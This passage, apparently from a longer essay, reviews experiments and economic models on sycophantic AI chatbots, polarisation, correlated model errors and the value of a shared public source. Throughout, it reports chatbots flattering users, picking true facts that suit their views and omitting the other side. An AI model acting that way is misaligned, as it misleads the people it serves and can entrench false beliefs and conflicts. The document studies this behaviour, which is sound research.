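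Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply, in points on scales that run to 7.

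| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

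Repairing the conflict meant, for example, apologizing or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the flattering one. Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly reduced the effect of flattery on people's judgment. In the live chats, participants were about as likely to call the flattering chatbot objective as the critical one, so many of them can't have noticed the flattery.

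The comparison exaggerates the case against flattery, though. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The results therefore show the difference between a chatbot that always approves and one that always condemns, and people's preference for the first doesn't prove that they would prefer it to an honest one. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

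The experiment also left out the other person in the quarrel. In one of the examples that Cheng and colleagues used to jog people's memories, someone who wanted to keep a party small didn't invite a sibling, who was hurt. Suppose the host consults a flattering chatbot and comes away surer of being right and less inclined to apologize. The sibling can consult the same chatbot and be flattered too. Each then waits for the other to apologize, believing that an objective adviser is on their side. The flattering chatbot in the experiment raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, so neither sibling would have much reason to suspect that the other had received the same reassurance.

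Other work supports the finding that people like agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. But the economists Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not want more sycophancy.

### A thousand users and one reference

If people do value tailored answers, their individually sensible choices can still leave everybody worse off. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it commonly affects public goods.

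Suppose 1,000 people use a model. Tailored answers are worth 1 point to anyone who gets them. The common reference is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of users who get uniform answers, and every user receives that benefit, including those with tailored answers. For example, if Ruth's neighbours all work from the same crash figures, the council meeting goes better for her even if her own answers are tailored.

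When everyone gets uniform answers, each user has 10 points. If Ruth switches to tailored answers, she gains 1 point, but the reference falls in value from 10 to 9.99, so she is 0.99 better off. Each of the other 999 users loses 0.01, for a total of 9.99. Her gain is the same however many others have already switched, so everyone has the same reason to switch.

| Users with uniform answers | Each of them has | Each user with tailored answers has | Total |
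|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | – | 10,000 |
| 999 | 9.99 | 10.99 | 9,991 |
| 500 | 5 | 6 | 5,500 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 1,000 |

At every stage, users who get tailored answers do better than those who don't, but at the end each user has 1 point instead of 10.

More generally, let t be the value of tailoring to one user, c the value of a complete common reference to one user, and N the number of users. A user gains by switching whenever t is greater than c/N, but if t is less than c, everyone is worse off once all users have switched. With hundreds of millions of users, c/N is almost nothing, so even a slight preference for tailored answers would be enough to start users switching.

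The values of 1 and 10 are invented, and the result assumes that a user has to choose between tailoring and the reference. If Ruth can have a tone that suits her and the same facts as Tom, she gets both benefits and the problem disappears. The result also assumes that the shared answers are accurate. A reference that is often wrong could be worth less than 1. The reference could also lose value faster than the share of uniform users falls. If it works only when both people in an argument have uniform answers, it keeps about a quarter of its value when half of users have them.

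The assumption that Ruth keeps the benefit after switching is more doubtful. She can still enjoy a better council meeting, but she can't use her own tailored answer to settle an argument with Tom. If only people with uniform answers benefited from the common reference, Ruth would give up 10 points to gain 1 by switching, so she would stay. Switching would benefit her only if fewer than 10 per cent of users had uniform answers. The common reference would then be stable once most people had it, but hard to build from nothing. The truth probably lies between the two versions.

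### Why the default matters, and what competition does to it

A developer chooses the reward signals, writes the instructions and sets the default, so it can move all 1,000 people from 1 point to 10 with a single decision, without having to persuade each of them. Ruth might even welcome this, because she could prefer tailored answers for herself and still vote for a rule that gave everyone uniform ones.

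The developer has to notice that the rule is worth having, and its usual tools won't show this. Suppose it runs an A/B test that gives tailored answers to 10 of its 1,000 users. Those 10 now have 10.9 points each and the other 990 have 9.9, so tailoring appears to win by a point. But everyone started with 10, and the total has fallen from 10,000 to 9,910. The test can't detect the loss because it falls equally on both groups. A developer that follows its A/B tests will therefore tailor its answers, even if it wants to give its users the most value.

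Competition between developers makes the shared reference even harder to maintain. In the first version of the example, if a developer with 300 of the 1,000 users tailors all their answers, each of them ends up 2 points worse off, because they lose 3 points of value from the reference and gain only 1 from tailoring. If a developer with 50 users does the same, each of them ends up half a point better off. So only the large developer has a reason not to tailor. But each of its users can gain 0.99 points by leaving for a rival that does. The large developer can't easily charge for the reference either, because its rivals' customers benefit from it without paying.

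Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and they suggest that regulators require sycophancy audits before models are released. Their evidence about the market is limited, because participants said after a single session that they would return, and nobody checked whether they did. ChatGPT's users turned against the flattering GPT-4o within days. As Williams and Matthews stress, developers also have commercial reasons to make their models accurate, and most of the models in Timoneda's tests held steady on climate change despite competition.

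Those pressures do more to prevent false statements than misleading omissions. A false statement about the climate can embarrass a company or get it sued, and anyone can check it. If a reply tells Ruth about the rear-end collisions but leaves out the fall in injuries, it contains no error for a customer to complain about, and Ruth may well give it a thumbs-up.

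## Do agreeable answers drive people's beliefs apart?

In the earlier calculation, Ruth and Tom trusted a model that always agreed with them, which drove their beliefs further apart. But that model gave them only a verdict. Real replies contain reasons, and Ruth may learn something from them even if the model picked them to please her. We therefore need experiments to tell whether flattery polarizes people in practice, and so far their results seem to conflict.

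### Guessing a rule with an agreeable partner

For *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were in it. The chatbot replied with another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again, for three guesses in all.

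A natural first guess is narrower than the true rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't reveal the mistake, but 2, 8, 14 would because it fits only the true rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
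|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's users did about as badly as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess. Praise doesn't seem to explain the poor results. In a fifth group, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule with a chatbot that enthusiastically validated their thinking but had no instructions about sequences.

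The confirming chatbot misled people with sequences that all obeyed the rule. In the terms used for the speed cameras, this was a fault of emphasis. The fault was unusually harmful in this puzzle because the chatbot was the only source of evidence and most people finished within minutes. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better alone.

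No one in the puzzle started on an opposing side, but the mathematical argument behind it implies polarization. Suppose 1,000 residents each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the cameras work. Each repeatedly tells a model whether they think the cameras work, and the probability that they say yes equals their current belief. The model replies with the kind of evidence they would expect to see if that opinion were true, and they mistake it for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths show that the average belief stays at 60 per cent, because the model adds no information about whether the cameras work. But each resident grows more certain one way or the other, until about 600 are sure that the cameras work and 400 are sure that they don't, regardless of the truth.

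### How true facts can mislead a careful reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user starts out giving each answer to a yes-or-no question a 50 per cent chance of being right. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Sometimes it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. Otherwise, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, making something up if necessary.

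The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Users almost never became 99 per cent certain of the false answer when the chatbot never flattered them. When it always flattered them, half did, and the other half became certain of the truth. Even a chatbot that flattered in one round out of ten misled significantly more users than an honest one.

Banning false statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it. To see why, suppose the speed cameras do work and each day brings two new facts about the road. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the cameras. If the cameras did nothing, that chance would be 40 per cent.

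An impartial model that picks one of the two facts at random gives Ruth one that is unfavourable to the cameras on 40 per cent of days, and over time she learns the truth. But at least one of the two facts is unfavourable on 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, of days, so a model that looks for a true fact Ruth will like can give her an unfavourable one that often. That is slightly more often than she would expect even if the cameras were useless, so if she thinks the model is choosing at random, she grows surer that they are useless. Each unfavourable fact cuts her odds that the cameras work by a third, and each favourable one raises them by half. After eight more unfavourable facts than favourable ones, her belief that the cameras work has fallen from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent. If she voices her doubts every day, this takes about a month on average. Tom hears something favourable on 84 per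 cent of days.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned that the chatbot may flatter and estimates from its replies how often it does. This user went wrong much less often than an unwarned one, but still more often than with an honest chatbot when the real rate of flattery was between 10 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, the flattery became easy to spot. Selected truths misled warned users more than invented claims did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

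A simulation can show that agreeable answers can mislead even someone who reasons carefully, but it can't show how often they mislead real people. The simulated user also has no other source of views, such as a newspaper, friends or a neighbour who disagrees.

### Political opinions after a short chat

Some of the clearest evidence on real opinions comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, in a control group, about owning cats and dogs. For the gun control chats, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to validate the participant's view and another to question it, and gave a third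 no instructions.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. But the version without instructions, which is closest to what people use at home, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would.

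The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. The flattering chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but Iyer reports no such difference when neither did. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. People also tended to regard the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the flattering ones were giving them one side of the story.

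Other studies of standard models also find little polarization. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six widely used models about policy proposals or, in a control group, travel. The policy chats increased the spread of opinions by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed.

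That isn't entirely reassuring, because people had moved closer together on the same questions in another setting. The researchers took the questions from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question competing experts and discuss the issues in small groups. In those polls, the gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points. The polls differed from the chats in many ways, including that people in the polls had to listen to each other.

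Beliefs about facts seem harder to shift by flattery. Britain's AI Security Institute compared ordinary GPT-4o with a version instructed to support whatever the user already believed. People used them to research claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report that the instruction made no detectable difference to how people's belief in true and false statements changed. A model may have less room to please users when they are checking a specific claim than when they are discussing gun control.

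### Flattery against a neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more certain they were right in a quarrel, but they compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always condemned. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports five studies and includes a neutral chatbot. A model wrote each of the neutral chatbot's replies, and a second step removed any validating language.

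In the longest of the studies, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or used no chatbot. The researchers picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that flattery could do real harm. Users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

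In a separate study of 1,099 people that looked at interpersonal conflicts, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured somewhat different things, but this result suggests that part of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

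Ibrahim and colleagues did find harm to people's relationships. Over the three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, and by the end they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. These effects are small, and they don't measure how far apart people's beliefs are.

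### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that agreeable answers polarize people. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 used in earlier economics research. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest money, what a household's tax bill would be, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Many of the decisions affected what they were paid.

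Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either went straight to the decision or spent about three minutes discussing it with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had two versions. One imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. To see whether this polarized people, the economists compared the average final choices of those who had leaned one way with the choices of those who had leaned the other. They measured the gap in standard deviations, based on how widely choices varied among people who had no chat.

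| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' final choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot brought the groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between them. Both groups moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit, but it didn't leave people significantly further apart than no chat did.

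The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The economists found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. Only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even borderline evidence of polarization.

The headline figure may slightly overstate the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in those any randomness tends to pull the groups together, since someone already at one end can only move towards the other. When the economists replaced the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about which option was right, the overall convergence fell to 0.13. But randomness can't explain all the convergence, because people also made smaller errors on the tasks with correct answers after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

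Participants also guessed what share of other people would choose above a certain level, and the ordinary chatbot brought these guesses 0.11 standard deviations closer together. So even though it favoured each user's side in private chats, it gave people on opposite sides slightly more of a common reference for what everyone else would do.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3 per cent of them predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only six predicted the actual result, that the chatbot would bring choices together even though sycophancy itself would push them apart.

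### Why one-sided advice can still bring people closer

The economists suggest that people have often overlooked the arguments against their own leaning, so hearing a few of those matters more than hearing the familiar ones again. Suppose there are five good arguments on each side of the speed camera debate. Ruth has thought of four against the cameras and one in favour, so her side is three ahead. A model gives her all five arguments against and three in favour, which is about as lopsided as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Ruth has gained one argument for her side and at least two for Tom's, so her side is now at most two ahead and she has moved towards him.

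If the model had given her only one argument in favour, her side would have stayed three ahead at best. If she already knew that argument, her side would now be four ahead. The same bias towards agreement can therefore bring people's beliefs closer together or drive them apart, depending on how much of the other side's case they hear.

People may also discount flattery, as an employer discounts glowing references if every candidate has them. A little validation may also make them more willing to listen to the rest of the reply. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes. But it is evidence against the idea that obvious flattery simply backfires, because more flattery would then have produced more convergence.

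### Will models become more flattering?

A reassuring result from spring 2026 would mean less if companies had a strong reason to make their models more sycophantic, but Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign of one. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task. The differences are tiny, and the last is only borderline significant, but they don't suggest that people want more flattery.

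Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. However, their participants chose between some flattery and little or none, while the economists' participants chose between a fair amount and a lot. People may like about as much flattery as current products provide. The subject probably matters too. People who picked the flattering chatbot for a personal problem often said that it understood them best, and few people need to feel understood when they are calculating their taxes.

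Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering version. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. If the slight upward trend were real, models would take about ten more years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version, and even that version didn't polarize choices.

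This comparison covers only the first reply to someone the model knows nothing else about. Jain and colleagues found that a stored user profile could make some models far more agreeable, so a product with a long memory might be more sycophantic than the same model appears here. More encouragingly, people who used AI at least weekly converged more in their beliefs after talking to the ordinary chatbot than people who used AI less often.

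### How all these results can be true

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask what each study compared the flattery with.

| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random true examples | More certainty, less discovery |
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to flatter | A chat about pets | More extreme and more certain attitudes |
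| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | A chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructed to flatter | A neutral chatbot | No significant difference in certainty |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Choices closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructed to flatter | No chat | No significant change in the gap |

A sycophantic model can be better than no model but worse than an honest one. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cameras helped. A sycophantic reply might move her to 30 per cent, and a neutral one to 45. Researchers would find that the sycophantic model improved her estimate if they compared it with no chat, but worsened it if they compared it with the neutral model.

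The choice experiment allows a rough estimate of how much sycophancy reduced convergence. Across its tasks and its two chatbots, each extra percentage point in the share of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that relationship also held for a balanced chatbot, cutting the share from 62 per cent to 50 would bring people another 0.13 standard deviations closer, for a total of about 0.35. Nobody tested such a chatbot, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that ordinary sycophancy may be preventing more than a third of the convergence users could have had.

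The studies also measured different outcomes. People can become more certain while their views move closer together. This happened in the choice experiment, where the ordinary chatbot left people surer that they had made the best decision. If Ruth went from a vague 20 per cent to a confident 40, that would count as increased confidence in one study and reduced polarization in another. Attitudes to gun control may also change differently from decisions about savings, because people see those attitudes as part of who they are and have already heard most of the arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery might polarize people in such areas.

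The information that comes with the flattery probably matters most. In the number puzzle, a confirming sequence gave people no information that could correct them. In the political experiments, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but validation without facts did not. In the choice experiment, over a third of the chatbot's arguments went against the user, and the balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattering language did. These results suggest that developers who want to avoid polarization should worry more about which facts a model leaves out than about its tone.

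### Two people, one dispute and a longer time

None of these studies tested whether two people who have consulted the same model can still settle a dispute. The participants whose choices converged never met. Suppose Ruth's confidence in a claim rises from 20 to 30 per cent and Tom's falls from 80 to 70. Their views are now closer, but each has a reply from the model that mostly supports their own side and can show it the next time they argue. They could easily be no better at reaching agreement.

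The closest thing to a test is a small experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or gave both sides, and then with a person. After the chatbot stage, 59 per cent of those the chatbot had opposed had changed their position, compared with 33 per cent of those it had supported and 31 per cent of those who had heard both sides.

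After talking to the supportive chatbot, people expressed agreement in 49 per cent of their exchanges with the next person they talked to, compared with 39 per cent after the balanced chatbot and 31 per cent after the opposing one. This is weak evidence against the idea that flattery makes people more combative. But the other person was a research assistant following a script, who disagreed for about ten minutes and then moved towards consensus. Ruth can't expect that from Tom, who has his own flattering chatbot. The question also had no factual answer that a shared reference could have supplied.

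A better test would recruit pairs who disagree about a checkable fact and let both people consult a model before they talk. Some pairs would get tailored answers and others uniform ones. The researchers could then measure how many pairs agreed on the fact, and whether people believed what their partner said the model had told them. They would also need to track pairs who never talk. Ibrahim and colleagues found in one of their shorter studies that after a flattering chat, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

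The effects over months are also unknown, though a single conversation may not matter for long. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People felt warmer towards the other party when its chatbot agreed with them, but none of the conversations made their own positions more or less extreme. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

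However, people who use a chatbot every day don't leave a month for its effects to fade. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists reinforcing delusions among the risks that build up through small shifts over many sessions and that a single-session test would miss. People may also give a model more information to tailor its answers to over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to their chatbot and told it more about themselves from one session to the next.

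The three-week study came closest to normal use, but its chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and many commercial chatbots do. In the example of the two daily facts, Ruth became almost certain of something false after about a month of selected truths, and the change on any one day would have been too small for most experiments to detect.

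## Could one answer for everyone be worse than many?

Suppose the police record some injury crashes on the camera road under the wrong heading, and a uniform model gives the whole town the mistaken count. Nobody notices, because the residents who kept their own tally stopped once they could ask the model. The company behind the model could also change the figure on purpose, and everyone would have the new one by the afternoon. With many separate sources, some would still be wrong, but in different directions, and no single owner could change them all. Much of this objection applies even to a very accurate model.

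### When mistakes stop cancelling

Suppose 100 residents each estimate how many injury crashes the cameras will prevent over ten years, and each is typically off by 10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average estimate is typically off by only 1. A model then gives everyone the same estimate, typically off by 5. Each resident sensibly gives it four times as much weight as their own guess, which reduces their individual error from 10 to about 4.5. But the average is now typically off by 4, because the model's error is in every estimate and can't cancel. A council that relied on the average would therefore have an error four times as large, even though each resident is better informed.

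This depends heavily on the residents' errors being independent, and people who read the same local paper tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two residents' errors is 0.2, their average is typically off by 4.6 without the model and 4.1 with it, so the model helps slightly. It does harm when the correlation is below about 0.16. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so the model could help or harm a real crowd.

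Asking several models may not restore the lost independence, because language models often make related errors. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews research on advice, which finds that extra advisers help most when their errors are unrelated. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

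In the earlier example, agreement between two independent models gave Ruth and Tom evidence of 81 to 1. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, their agreement would give evidence of only about 11 to 1, hardly more than the 9 to 1 from a single model.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem, though. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Unpredictable events therefore raise the correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, which the analyst has to choose. People as well as models pick tempting wrong answers on multiple-choice tests.

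There is also little sign so far that models' errors have spread to skilled forecasters. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than we would expect from a crowd moving towards the truth. But the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are an unusual group, and at the time they were much more accurate than the models they might have copied.

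Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in hiring. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing, in 2021, that a scoring rule can look like the best choice for each employer and still leave society worse off if they all use it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake. Variety also matters more in hiring than in questions of fact, because a second employer with a different opinion gives an applicant another chance. A second wrong crash count helps Ruth only if it prompts her to check the first.

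### Why people lean on what everyone has read

The residents above cared only about being right. People often also want to match each other, which gives a shared source even more influence. Morris and Shin developed the standard model of this effect in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with central banks and financial markets in mind.

Suppose each resident has to name a figure for θ, the number of crashes prevented. Everyone sees the same public estimate y, and resident i also has a private estimate xᵢ from their own experience. The errors in the estimates are independent. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by its average squared error, so halving the typical error makes it four times as precise. The public estimate has precision α, and each private estimate has precision β.

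Each resident wants to be close to the truth and close to what others say. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1. The best figure to name is then

aᵢ = (1 − r) × (i's estimate of θ) + r × (i's estimate of the average figure others will name).

Suppose the model's public estimate is 3, Tom's private estimate is 7, and the two are equally precise. His best estimate of the truth is 5, so he expects other people's private estimates to average 5 as well. But he knows that they have also seen the 3, so he expects their best estimates to average 4. He expects them to expect an average of 3.5, and each further guess about what others think others think is closer to the public estimate of 3.

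To find where this ends, suppose everyone puts a weight k on their private estimate and 1 − k on the public one. Tom then expects the average figure to be k times his estimate of θ plus (1 − k)y. Substituting this into the formula above and solving for k gives

k = β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)).

If Tom cared only about the truth, r would be 0 and k would be β/(α + β), or one half. If r is ¾, k is only one fifth, and he names 3.8 instead of 5. It is rational for him to trade some accuracy for agreement, but everyone else does the same, and together they throw away most of what they know privately.

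Morris and Shin judge the outcome only by how close people's figures are to the truth, because in their model any gain one person makes from matching others is another's loss. The average squared error is

L = (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

Making the public estimate more precise has two effects on L. It removes some error from the public estimate, but it also makes people rely on that estimate more. Differentiating L with respect to α shows that more public precision does harm when

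β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r)),

and only if r is above one half. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) equals ⅛ − 2(r − ¾)², so it can never exceed ⅛, and the ratio on the right can never be below 8. A slightly better public source therefore does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as it is.

### How good does the shared answer have to be?

Readers took Morris and Shin's result as a warning against openness. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, used the factor of 8 to argue the opposite. That factor is a minimum and applies only when r is ¾. At r = ⅝ or ⅞, private information has to be more than 10⅔ times as precise as public information. A central bank spends far more on data than any one trader, so Svensson thought it very unlikely that its information would be that much worse.

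Svensson also compared having a public source with having none. Having one is better whenever α is greater than β(2r − 1). Since 2r − 1 is always below 1, a public source that is as precise as private information is always better than none. The table shows the case most favourable to Morris and Shin's warning, with r = ¾ and a private precision of 1.

| Precision of the shared answer | Weight on own information that would be most accurate | Weight people actually give it | Average squared error |
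|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared answer) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| ⅛ | 89% | 67% | 1.33 |
| ½ | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 0.22 |

A model that is more accurate than each of its users therefore leaves them better off than having no model, however much they care about matching each other. A good model probably meets this condition easily for most questions of general knowledge, such as whether speed cameras usually reduce injuries.

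A model that gives everyone the same answer is less likely to pass on things that users have seen for themselves. If the residents know their road well and the model has only an old news report, its precision may be a quarter of theirs. Improving the model would help, but the town would do even better if nobody asked it. The same problem can arise with breaking news, when people at the scene may know more than the model and everyone else is watching to see what others believe.

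In their 2006 reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but added that if people care about almost nothing except matching each other, a public source is worth having only if it is nearly as precise as private information. They also pointed out that the original model assumed independent public and private errors, an assumption that fails if a mistaken belief has already spread.

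Their example of this second problem fits language models rather well. Suppose the local paper has misreported the crash figures, and this mistake accounts for half of the squared error in each resident's estimate. A model could use only an independent source, or combine it with another source that contains the paper's mistake. If the two sources are equally accurate, combining them halves the model's average squared error, from 1 to 0.5. But with r at one half, the residents' average squared error is 0.39 if they get the combined estimate and 0.35 if they get the independent one. The more accurate model is less useful to them because its estimate contains a mistake that is already in theirs.

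Svensson replied that a central bank which averages many private estimates should pick up the common mistake only half as strongly. The combined estimate is then clearly more accurate, with an error of 0.20. Even in the unfavourable version, either estimate is better than having no shared source, which would leave the error at 0.50. The example shows that a developer can't judge a model's usefulness from its accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that people are better off without a shared answer. Spiro found some evidence that models have inherited people's errors. Across five subject areas, the models' pattern of bias closely resembled that of human forecasts from before ChatGPT, although five areas is a very small sample.

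Later work has both strengthened and weakened the result. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found a much stronger case against public information when the central bank also acts on the economy directly, but a model that only answers questions has no such power. Other papers changed the assumption that matching has no value to society, and some of them found that more public information is beneficial. That assumption seems wrong for Ruth and Tom. If the residents can agree on a figure, they can move on to deciding whether to narrow the road, and Morris and Shin's measure doesn't count this benefit.

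Svensson's argument doesn't solve the problem with the average of the 100 residents. Morris and Shin briefly consider a planner who cares about how accurate the average is. In a large group, this planner would want people to rely almost entirely on their own information, even if the public source were much better than any one person's. Morris and Shin also note that people have less reason to gather information they will hardly use. If so, the residents who stopped counting crashes were responding sensibly to having a model, but the town lost its only way to check the model.

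### A model that learns from its own readers

The discussion so far has treated the model as an outside source, but language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write what models have told them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this feedback loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*.

In their model, each person begins with one piece of independent evidence. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to and the AI's latest answer. The AI then updates its answer:

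new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs.

If ρ is close to 1, the AI updates slowly. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how close their shared belief is to the equally weighted average of everyone's original evidence.

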